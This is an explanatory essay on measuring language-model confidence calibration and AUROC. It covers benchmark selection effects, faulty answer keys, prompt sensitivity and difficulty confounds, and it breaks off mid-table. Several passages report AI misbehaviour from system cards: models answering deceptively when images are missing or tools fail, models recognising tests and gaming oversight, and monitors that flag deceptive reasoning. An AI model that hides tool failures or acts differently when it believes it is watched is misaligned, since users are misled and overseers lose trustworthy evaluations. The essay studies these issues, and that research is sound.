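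Phan and colleagues interpret the high calibration errors as a sign that the models hallucinate, or make up answers. The models were very confident about questions they could not answer, which would have badly misled anyone who relied on those answers. But the errors don't show how overconfident GPT-4o is in general, because the organisers had rejected nearly all the questions it answered correctly. The same confidence scores could have been far closer to its accuracy on the full set of submissions. The organisers could check this by also measuring calibration on the rejected submissions.

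*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) raises the separate objection that a model could make up every answer and still have a calibration error of zero, if it gave each answer 0% confidence. A model that was always right but always gave 0% confidence would have an error of 100%.

Newer models do much better on the exam. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* puts Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the text questions. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which covers all 2,500 questions, the top model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. That error is less than half of GPT-4o's, but higher accuracy alone could explain the improvement. A model that always gave 90% confidence would have a calibration error of 87% at GPT-4o's accuracy and 35% at the top model's.

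Comparisons between models of similar accuracy are more informative. The models in second and third place on that leaderboard both answer about 46.5% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. Difficulty can't explain this difference, since both models do equally well on the same questions. The filter could still have affected one model more than the other, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference in how the models report confidence.

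### Wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps questions models get wrong will also collect questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer counts as having failed, and the question passes. Suppose 2% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% of the others correctly. If the authors keep only the questions it "fails", about 9% of the resulting benchmark will have wrong keys:

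$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.20} \approx 0.09$$

Expert review can remove some faulty questions, but not all. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in their public set, even after two rounds of auditing.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors affect calibration. Experts checked the exam and corrected faulty questions and answers, and the researchers then tested the same models on the text questions from both versions. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. On the full set, its accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, and its calibration error fell from 45% to 36%. Calibration improved for every model in the comparison.

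These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the experts could check each official answer against answers from several leading models. They may have been more likely to notice an error when the models' answers differed from the key than when the models had made the same mistake. Still, part of the overconfidence measured on the original exam evidently came from the exam itself. Even with corrected keys, the questions were still selected for difficulty, so the remaining 36% is not an estimate of GPT-5.2's calibration error on ordinary questions either.

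### The same dispute about people

Psychologists argued over a similar problem in the 1990s. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposed that people often answer quiz questions using cues that usually work. A German student who doesn't know which of two cities is larger might choose the one with a team in the top football league. If this cue gives the right answer for 80% of all pairs of cities, the student should be 80% confident in it. But an experimenter looking for interesting questions may prefer pairs for which the obvious answer is wrong. If she keeps every misleading pair and only half of the others, the student's accuracy falls to 67%, as in the example with 1,000 answers. She can do this without seeing the student's answers, because the cue fails on the same pairs every time.

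To test the idea, they drew 25 large West German cities at random and asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions of the usual kind. On the general-knowledge questions, their mean confidence was 66.7% and their accuracy was 52.9%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the city pairs, their mean confidence was 70.8% and their accuracy was 71.7%, so they were not overconfident.

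Juslin, Winman and Olsson found the same pattern across 130 data sets. Average overconfidence was about 9 points when experimenters selected the questions, and about 1 point when the questions were a representative sample of some subject.

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, objected that the city pairs were also much easier than the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect could explain the result. They drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which state had the larger population, the higher voter turnout or the higher rate of high-school graduation. Accuracy was 68% for population, 51% for turnout and 50% for graduation. Although no experimenter had picked out misleading pairs, people were overconfident by about 7, 8 and 16 points. Juslin, Winman and Olsson replied that in their larger collection, selected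 questions produced more overconfidence than randomly drawn questions of equal difficulty.

Later experiments found that random sampling of questions removed much of the overconfidence in one kind of task but did not make people well calibrated in another. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, sampled questions from a variety of topics and used methods that separate real bias from the effects of chance. People showed little general overconfidence when they chose between two answers, though it varied by topic. But when they had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, their ranges were far too narrow.

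## How real use differs from a benchmark apart from difficulty

Suppose two customers ask the company's model the same question, and the model is equally likely to get it right for both. One customer types a single clear sentence. The other puts the question at the end of a long complaint, which comes after the company's instructions about tone and format. The two answers can get different confidence scores because the score depends on all the text the model receives. A benchmark could therefore match the difficulty of customers' questions exactly and still misrepresent the model's calibration in real use.

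### The text around the answer

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang measured how much the surrounding text alone can change a confidence score. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short questions, for 20 combinations. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the grade fixed. They then put different text before the answer and used its new token probabilities to recalculate the length-adjusted score, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$.

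| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| A request for only a short guess, the question, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| A request for a guess and its probability, the question, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The models had originally written their answers after the last of these prompts. A bare question probably invites a full sentence, which would make a one-word answer unlikely as wording even if it is correct. The prompt also changed how the answers ranked against each other, since raising every score equally would not have increased AUROC.

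Average ECE was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) as after the full prompt (0.308), but in a typical combination it changed by 0.287, rising in some and falling in others. Scores were below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the full prompt, so which prompt gave better calibration depended on how hard the questions were. If accuracy is 80%, a constant score of 0.73 is off by 0.07 and a constant score of 0.15 is off by 0.65. If accuracy is 30%, the errors are 0.43 and 0.15. The company could use an easy benchmark to choose its prompt and end up with the wrong one for harder questions.

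Kim and Kang also compared the token score with stated confidence by subtracting one expected calibration error (ECE) from the other. Changing the text moved this difference by 0.287 on average, close to its original size of 0.304, and in 8 combinations it reversed which score was better calibrated. A stricter grading rule moved the difference by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the full prompt. Using only the first token's probability moved it by about 0.05, and changing how ECE was estimated moved it by less than 0.03.

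The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It was small for four of the five original models when they chose from lettered options, so a multiple-choice benchmark can make a score look more stable than it will be with free-text answers. The experiment did not cover closed models, long answers, conversations or reasoning before the answer. An adjustment learned with one prompt did not carry over to another, so the practical advice is to check confidence with the exact prompt that will be used for customers' questions.

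A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on three benchmarks and found that the models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence improved calibration by up to 26%, with no retraining. A company that measured calibration on the model's own replies should not expect the same result when the model checks drafts written by staff.

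### Long conversations and missing context

A benchmark of separate questions leaves out conversations, where the text before an answer includes every earlier message. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) is about this setting.

Conversations also change which questions a model receives. A customer who gets a correct reply usually stops writing, so follow-up messages come disproportionately from customers whose questions the model answered incorrectly. If the model's confidence doesn't fall on the second attempt, it may be overconfident, and its bias toward its own answers could make it more confident when it repeats the mistake.

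Other customers leave out something the model needs, such as a screenshot that failed to upload. OpenAI tests an extreme version of this by removing the images from questions about scientific charts. The model should respond by pointing out that the chart is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the older model o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

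The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking failed this test 54% of the time under lenient rules about the form of the answer, and 88.8% of the time under strict rules such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.1 failed about 34% of the time under both. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's result to the model putting the format instruction ahead of abstaining. Companies often impose such formats so that other software can read the reply, and a format with no room for "I can't see the image" may remove the only sign of doubt. These tests record whether a model answers, not how much confidence it reports, so they show a risk to calibration but do not measure calibration.

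### Tools and search

A search tool changes a model's chance of answering the same question correctly, so it can affect calibration even when the mix of questions stays the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that 88.0% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers to ChatGPT queries contained no errors without search, and 93.9% contained none with it. If the model gave every answer 88% confidence, it would be calibrated without search and underconfident by about 6 points with it. A model calibrated with search would instead be overconfident by about 6 points whenever the search service went down, unless it lowered its confidence during the outage.

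Models don't always admit that a tool has failed. When OpenAI made every browsing call return an error, o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time, gpt-5-thinking 11% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 9.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test in which the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models are evidently better at admitting these failures, but a benchmark run with working tools doesn't test for this.

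### Questions with several right answers

Some confidence scores can be too low when a question has more than one right answer. Suppose a customer asks how to export a report, and there are four equally good ways. If the model describes each one in a quarter of its samples, agreement among the samples gives a confidence of 0.25, although every answer is correct. Merging answers with the same meaning would not help, because the four methods are different. Token probabilities have a similar problem, since the model spreads its probability over all four.

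A model's confidence in an answer can depend on how the answer is spelled. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted forms of the same correct answer and asked how likely each was to be right. Where the forms differed, the models were about 15 points more confident in the dataset's standard form.

Grading is also less certain in real use. In the same study, accepting only exact matches lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7% on three of the question sets. This made any confidence score on those answers more overconfident by 10.6 points, although neither the answers nor the scores had changed. A company grading replies to customers has to decide whether one that omits a step, or solves the problem in an unusual way, counts as right, and a stricter standard will make the same model appear more overconfident.

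### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI calls a model's written reasoning about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored "verbalized metagaming". If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result, OpenAI classes the behaviour as oversight gaming. The company treats awareness of being tested as a limit on its own safety evaluations, including those in which GPT-6 Astra did well.

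Recognising a benchmark could raise or lower a model's confidence. Most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that recognises one may guess at questions it would decline to answer for a customer. It might also take more care than usual, or report lower confidence if it predicts that a grader will punish overconfidence. OpenAI's evidence concerns misbehaviour in safety tests, so an effect on calibration is plausible but unproven. Simulating deployment with real tasks can make a test harder to recognise.

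### An error rate of 4.5% and an error rate of 40%

OpenAI's factuality results for gpt-5-thinking show how many of these differences can sit behind two numbers for the same model.

| | ChatGPT production traffic | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Prompts representative of real conversations | Short factual questions that had tripped up at least one OpenAI model |
| Web search | Yes | No |
| Unit of counting | Factual claim | Question |
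| Error rate | 4.5% | 40% |

The production figure comes from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the SimpleQA figure from the GPT-5 system card. The questions, the tools and the unit all differ between the two, so the roughly ninefold gap cannot be attributed to the question mix alone.

The unit makes a large difference. On SimpleQA, the model answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and left the remaining 5% unanswered. One question gets one grade. In production, an average response contained 7.2 correct claims, and an error rate of 4.5% implies roughly 0.34 wrong ones. If no response had more than one wrong claim, about a third of all responses would contain an error. If errors were independent, the share would be about 29%:

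$$1 - (1 - 0.045)^{7.5} \approx 0.29$$

OpenAI reports that 4.8% of responses contained at least one major error, but that figure excludes minor errors, which the 4.5% error rate per claim includes. A customer who acts on the whole reply needs all of it to be right, so a low error rate per claim can be falsely reassuring.

Search accounts for some of the gap too. OpenAI also graded claims on three public sets of long-answer prompts, two about concepts and objects and one about people's lives. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports error rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with search. Search cut the error rate on the prompts about people's lives by nearly three quarters.

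These public prompts also allow a closer comparison with real traffic, since the model, the use of search and the unit are the same. But this time the error rate was higher on real traffic, at 4.5%, than on the public prompts, where it was at most 1.0%. Real questions therefore looked far easier than one benchmark and harder than three others, though some of the gap between real traffic and the public prompts may come from their different grading procedures.

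The production figure depends on imperfect grading. A language model with web access looked for the errors, and people who checked its claims agreed with it only 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with a 4.5% error rate.

### Figures for newer models

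OpenAI has since changed what it reports. It reports that 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers had no errors, so 6.1% had at least one. The 6.1% isn't directly comparable with gpt-5-thinking's 4.8%, which counts only major errors. OpenAI judges GPT-5.2 Thinking to be on par with or slightly better than its predecessor on production prompts. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events.

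For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI measured factuality on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It checked whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns against reading the results as production rates, which it expects to be much lower. By flagging errors, users selected conversations in which models had failed, much as a hard benchmark is built from questions that models tend to get wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, list the same measure. It is useful for comparing models on cases known to cause errors, but it cannot replace the 4.5% figure.

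### What people ask in real use

OpenAI names writing, coding and health as three of ChatGPT's most common uses. Writing requests often have no right answer at all.

*From Conversation to Evaluation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a sample of software development conversations into eight kinds of task. The sample comes from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between users and ChatGPT. Questions about development knowledge were the most common at 39.6%, followed by requests to write code at 32.3%. Most existing benchmarks for knowledge questions ask about a particular piece of code, but only 27.5% of the knowledge conversations did. The others covered subjects such as databases and system design.

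They then checked 1,000 of the knowledge conversations by hand against the usual requirements for a benchmark: a single answer that doesn't change over time and that evidence can support. Only about 17% qualified. In many of the rest, ChatGPT's answer was wrong or the question had several valid answers.

Suppose a company wants to measure calibration on its own traffic, and 17% of its customers' questions are easy to grade, as with these questions. If the model were perfectly calibrated on that 17% but overconfident by 0.20 on the rest, its overall overconfidence would be about 0.17, but a test on only the easily graded questions would show none.

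Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from the conversations, but changed them a good deal. A language model used 3,000 conversations and related web pages to write new questions, each with a single answer. Models and people checked the 9,000 questions and kept 5,529. The main comparison of 21 models used only the harder half, the questions that at least one of four strong models had answered wrongly. So a benchmark "built from real user queries" can still differ from real use in wording, format and difficulty.

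### Calibration measured on deployment logs

Little published research, if any, measures the calibration of a language model's confidence scores directly on deployment logs. OpenAI's production figures come close, but they cover only errors, not how confident the model was in each claim.

OpenAI's monitoring for deception covers one form of overconfidence in real use: final answers that are more confident than the model's own reasoning. Before GPT-5.2's release, its monitors checked the reasoning behind large samples of real traffic and classed 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's behaviour as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. These rates also include fabricated citations, false reports about tools and other faults, so the share due to overconfidence is unknown. And because the monitors compare the answer with the reasoning instead of the facts, they don't count a wrong answer as overconfident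 if the reasoning was equally confident.

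## Why failure-prediction scores depend on the spread of difficulty

Customers usually ask a different mix of questions than a benchmark does, and that can raise or lower AUROC even if the confidence scores are exactly as good as before. This can happen even though AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores and stays the same under label shift, which may make it look safer than ECE to carry over from a benchmark to customers' questions.

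### Two perfectly calibrated cases

Suppose the company's model is perfectly calibrated and answers 70% of questions correctly, both on the benchmark and with customers. On the benchmark, half of its answers have 90% confidence and half have 50%. Customers' questions are more alike in difficulty, so half of the answers have 80% confidence and half have 60%. The table shows 200 answers from each setting.

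| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 90% confidence | 90 | 10 |
| Benchmark, 50% confidence | 50 | 50 |
| Customers, 80% confidence | 80 | 20 |
| Customers, 60% confidence | 60 | 40 |

Each set has 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which gives 8,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. On the benchmark, the right answer has higher confidence in 90 × 50 = 4,500 pairs and ties with the wrong one in 90 × 10 + 50 × 50 = 3,400. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 6,200/8,400, or 0.74. The same calculation for customers gives 5,200/8,400, or 0.62. Each confidence score still equals the probability of a correct answer, but an engineer who saw this drop might conclude that the scores had become less reliable.

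For the general formula, draw two answers at random, and let $H$ be the higher of their confidence scores and $L$ the lower. Since the scores are calibrated, the chance that the more confident answer is right and the other wrong is $H(1-L)$. The chance of the reverse is $L(1-H)$. AUROC compares the two over all pairs:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[H(1-L)]}{\mathbb{E}[H(1-L) + L(1-H)]}$$

When the scores tie, the two chances are equal, so the tie counts as half. The difference between the two chances is $H - L$. If accuracy is $a$, their sum averages $2a(1-a)$, the chance that exactly one of two random answers is right. Therefore

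$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[H-L]}{4a(1-a)}.$$

The numerator is the average gap in confidence between two randomly chosen answers. On the benchmark, half of the pairs have a gap of 0.4 and half have none, so the average is 0.2. Dividing this by 0.84 gives 0.24, so the score is 0.24 above the chance level of 0.5. With customers, the average gap is 0.1, so the score is 0.12 above chance.

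Dividing the average gap by $2a$ gives the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proposes the index as a measure of how well a calibrated predictor discriminates. So for calibrated scores, AUROC measures inequality in the answers' chances of being right, adjusted for average accuracy.

The adjustment can be large. If the scores spread evenly over a range of width $w$, the average gap is $w/3$, and the formula becomes the one in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023):

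$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w}{12\,a(1-a)}$$

*Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) gives two examples consistent with predicted risks that span only two percentage points. AUROC is 0.668 if the average risk is 1%, but 0.507 if it is 50%. The formula treats right and wrong answers alike, so a calibrated model that is 99% accurate, with scores between 98% and 100%, would also get 0.668. A very easy benchmark can therefore produce a respectable AUROC even when the scores hardly differ.

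The formula also limits the AUROC of any confidence score that depends only on the question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, notes that the best such score ranks questions by their expected accuracy $\mu(x)$. If expected accuracy is 80% on half of the customers' questions and 60% on the other half, no such score can have an AUROC above 0.62. A higher AUROC requires a score that can distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question.

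### Easy questions and right answers

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, show that a confidence score can separate easy questions from hard ones without separating right from wrong answers to the same question. In their example, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first question right nine times, and all ten responses have a score of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten have a score of 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, because every response to the same question has the same score.

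Bulut writes the relation as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both responses answer the same question. Most benchmark evaluations collect one response per question, so $\lambda$ is zero and their AUROC, however high, is based only on comparisons between responses to different questions.

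Pooling different kinds of question can even rank the worse of two scoring methods higher. Suppose the company's model answers 100 how-to questions and 100 account questions, and gets 80 of the how-to questions right but only 20 of the account questions. Method 1 gives high scores to all the how-to answers and low scores to all the account answers. Method 2 doesn't use the question type, and gives high scores to 75% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones in each group.

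| | How-to questions | Account questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, method 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, method 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Method 1 has the higher overall AUROC, but it would be useless to a team that handled only account questions. For this reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports AUROC pooled over its four question sets only for completeness. It warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods. This is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

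Telling easy questions from hard ones is still useful. The company drafts one reply to each message, and it would prevent many errors by leaving the easy questions to the model and sending the hard ones to a person. But if it drafted five replies to a message and sent the one with the highest confidence score, only the ability to distinguish correct and incorrect replies to the same question would help.

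### Results for five models

Zhou and colleagues measured both abilities in five open reasoning models, using two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. They collected 660,480 responses, an average of 512 per question for each model. Their main score was the logit gap, the difference in log probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. AUROC can be computed directly from this score, but measuring calibration requires first converting it into a probability of being correct.

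The table gives the chance that the right response had the larger gap, depending on whether the two responses answered the same question.

| Model | Same question | Different questions | All pairs (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
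| Mean | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

Even with hundreds of responses per question, about 99% of the right-wrong pairs came from different questions. The overall AUROC of 0.799 therefore depends very little on the AUROC within questions, which was 0.583. That figure gives more weight to questions with many right-wrong pairs, and weighting every question equally raises it to 0.615, which is still weak. The average log probability of the most likely token did worse, at 0.528 with equal weights.

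They also checked how much of the difference came from the choice of questions. When a model answered two questions with different accuracy, the one it answered more accurately had the larger average logit gap 74.0% of the time. They then dropped the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which left 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question. The figure fell to 66.6%, which was no longer clearly higher, statistically, than the 61.5% within questions. Dropping those questions narrowed the spread of difficulty without changing the remaining responses or their scores.

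The two kinds of information also appear at different points in a response. Scores from about the first 1,000 tokens could rank questions by difficulty but could hardly separate right from wrong responses to the same question. Scores from near the end separated them better. Zhou and colleagues used early scores to decide how many responses to draw and late scores to weight their votes. Compared with a majority vote over 256 responses, this cut the number of generated tokens by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%.

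Bulut found a more extreme case in research on predicting success from a model's internal activity. Published predictors report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, sometimes after only four tokens. A measure of difficulty that ignored the response being judged reached 0.873 on 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut also rebuilt a published predictor as closely as possible. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among responses to the same problem, so it had apparently learned to recognise hard problems. These results cover only the opening of responses from a few open models, so they don't rule out better signals later in a response.

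### Agents that take many steps

An agent can report its confidence at every step of a task, which adds another way to get a high AUROC. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that a step from a successful attempt may have higher confidence because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because of where the step falls in the attempt. Successful and failed attempts differ in length, so the step number alone can predict the outcome. For example, an agent can stop once it succeeds but carry on while it is failing, so late steps come mostly from failures.

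Four versions of AUROC separate these reasons:

| Version | Which steps it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step from a success with any step from a failure | Task difficulty, the attempt, the step number |
| Between-task | The same steps, after replacing each confidence with its task's average | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Steps from successes and failures at the same task | The attempt, the step number |
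| Depth-matched | Steps with the same number, from the same task | The attempt |

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by rewarding it when its confidence at each step matched the final outcome. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). On recorded attempts, pooled AUROC rose in all three. The baseline was a simple regression that used only step number and output length.

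| Pooled AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, after removing the effect of step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

The baseline, which doesn't use the confidence, beat the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Training still helped, since the last row is well above 0.5, whereas the same correction left the untrained confidence near chance. The WebShop figures are uncertain because the recordings contained only about 20 successful steps.

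Each recorded task had only one attempt, so Hathidara could not tell from the recordings whether the agent had learned to recognise hard tasks or failing attempts. In a live test on ALFWorld, the agent tried each task several times. Hathidara looked at the first three steps, where the step number alone does no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50). Under four versions of the reward, pooled AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Between-task AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one of those increases was statistically significant. Within-task AUROC did not rise significantly. The agent had mainly learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail.

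The within-task comparisons use only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a real improvement. On TextWorld, within-task AUROC over the first three steps did rise by 0.07, but Hathidara could not tell whether the reward for calibration caused the increase or the agent had just become better at reporting confidence in the required format.

The company could make the same mistake with long conversations, because customers who got a wrong reply are more likely to send follow-up messages. A confidence score that simply fell with each message could then have a good AUROC.

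### Confidence after removing the questions everyone agrees on

If confidence mostly measures difficulty, it should be much less informative among questions of similar difficulty. Two studies from 2026 tested this and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. For each question, they used data from all the models together to estimate how readily models said yes and how well they performed. They then removed questions where the share of models that said yes, or the share that answered correctly, was below 10% or above 90%.

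| Benchmark (asked before answering) | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, disputed questions only |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts) | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.277 | 0.149 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.038 | −0.028 |

The one clear exception came when the researchers asked models that had solved a MATH problem whether they could have done so without the extra help. The correlation stayed almost the same, at 0.344 compared with 0.360.

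Removing the easiest and hardest questions lowers most correlations, even if the relation between confidence and performance is unchanged, because the differences between questions shrink while the noise stays. If the noise stayed the same, the spread of difficulty would have to shrink to about a third of its original size to explain the fall in correlation on SQuAD, and to about a sixth on Omni-MATH. A narrower spread could plausibly explain much of the fall on SQuAD. It is a less likely explanation for the fall on Omni-MATH, although the researchers also filtered by confidence, which lowers the correlation further.

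Other results in the study support the researchers' view that models mainly share a rough sense of which questions are hard. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it could not, the first was hardly more likely to do better (the rank correlation on SQuAD was 0.037, where 0 means no relation). They also asked individual models the same confidence question 20 times. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own 20 judgements did.

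Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on nine benchmarks. For each model, they defined a question's difficulty as the share of the other three models that solved it (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1). When they compared right answers with wrong ones only at the same difficulty, the AUROC of stated confidence fell only from 0.765 to 0.736. It fell from 0.845 to 0.746 on the olympiad problems but did not fall on MMLU-Pro.

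Moran and Whiting mostly asked models to say yes or no to whether they could solve a question before trying it, and related the models' shared confidence to their shared performance, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked each model for a number after it had answered and reviewed its own work, and checked that number against its own answer. A failed attempt at a proof provides evidence that wasn't available beforehand. Moran and Whiting saw a hint of this too, since some reasoning models solved the mathematics problems while deciding whether they could, and this produced most of the apparent self-knowledge on those problems.

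The studies also control for difficulty differently. Zhang and colleagues kept questions that all three other models had solved, where a low confidence score may reveal a mistake peculiar to the tested model. Moran and Whiting removed nearly all such questions. Three other models also give only a coarse measure of difficulty, and questions that are equally hard for them may differ in difficulty for the tested model. The AUROC of 0.736 therefore includes some ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. It is not a within-question AUROC, which would require several answers to each question.

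*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that models' confidence separated correct from incorrect answers less well in African languages than in English, and that matching questions by their difficulty in English removed little of the gap. But questions matched this way were usually harder for the models in the African languages. The gap in AUROC closely followed the gap in accuracy (a correlation of 0.86), and the fitted AUROC gap was near zero where accuracy was equal. Lower accuracy may therefore explain much of what looks like worse confidence. To control for difficulty, an evaluator has to measure it for the model and language being tested.

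### The AUROC to expect from a given mix

Medical researchers can check whether a change in AUROC comes from the mix of patients or from the prediction model. They calculate the model-based c-statistic, the AUROC a model would have in a group of patients if all its predicted risks were correct. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes how to compute it by simulation. The researcher draws at least 100 artificial outcomes for each patient, using the predicted risk as the probability, and calculates AUROC from them.

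The method was tested on simulated patients with a single risk factor. A coefficient measures how strongly the factor affects the risk, and the prediction model learned a coefficient of about 3 from the original patients. The table shows the results for the largest samples.

| Patients | Standard deviation of the risk factor | True coefficient | Observed AUROC | Model-based AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
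| Similar to the original ones | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| More alike | 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| More varied, weaker effect | 1.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In the second row, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 because the patients were more alike. The model was still correct, and the model-based value fell by the same amount. In the third row, AUROC did not change, but the model had become worse. It still assumed a coefficient of 3 when the true one was 2, so its predictions were too extreme. If the true coefficient had been 3, AUROC would have reached 0.96 with patients this varied. Refitting the model would have corrected its predictions without raising AUROC, because the patients would have stayed in the same order.

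Real data can show the same contrast. Nieboer and colleagues built a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury, with an AUROC of 0.71, and tested it on patients from 14 other studies. In two of these studies, the AUROC fell by similar amounts, to 0.68 and 0.69, but for different reasons. The model-based values, which are the AUROCs expected for each study's patients if the model's predicted risks were correct, were 0.69 and 0.77. The first decline came mainly from a narrower mix of patients, while in the second study the model did much worse than expected.

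### Calculating it for a language model

The company can do the same with confidence scores, and it doesn't need to simulate anything. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the scores of $n$ answers and $\bar{c}$ is their mean, the formula for calibrated scores gives the expected AUROC directly:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|c_i - c_j|}{4\,\bar{c}\,(1-\bar{c})}$$

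The company can calculate the expected AUROC from all its customer traffic because this requires no grading. It then grades a random sample of replies and compares the observed AUROC with the expected one. Suppose the benchmark had the scores from the beginning of this section, with an AUROC of 0.74.

| Customers' scores | Accuracy at those scores | Expected AUROC | Observed AUROC |
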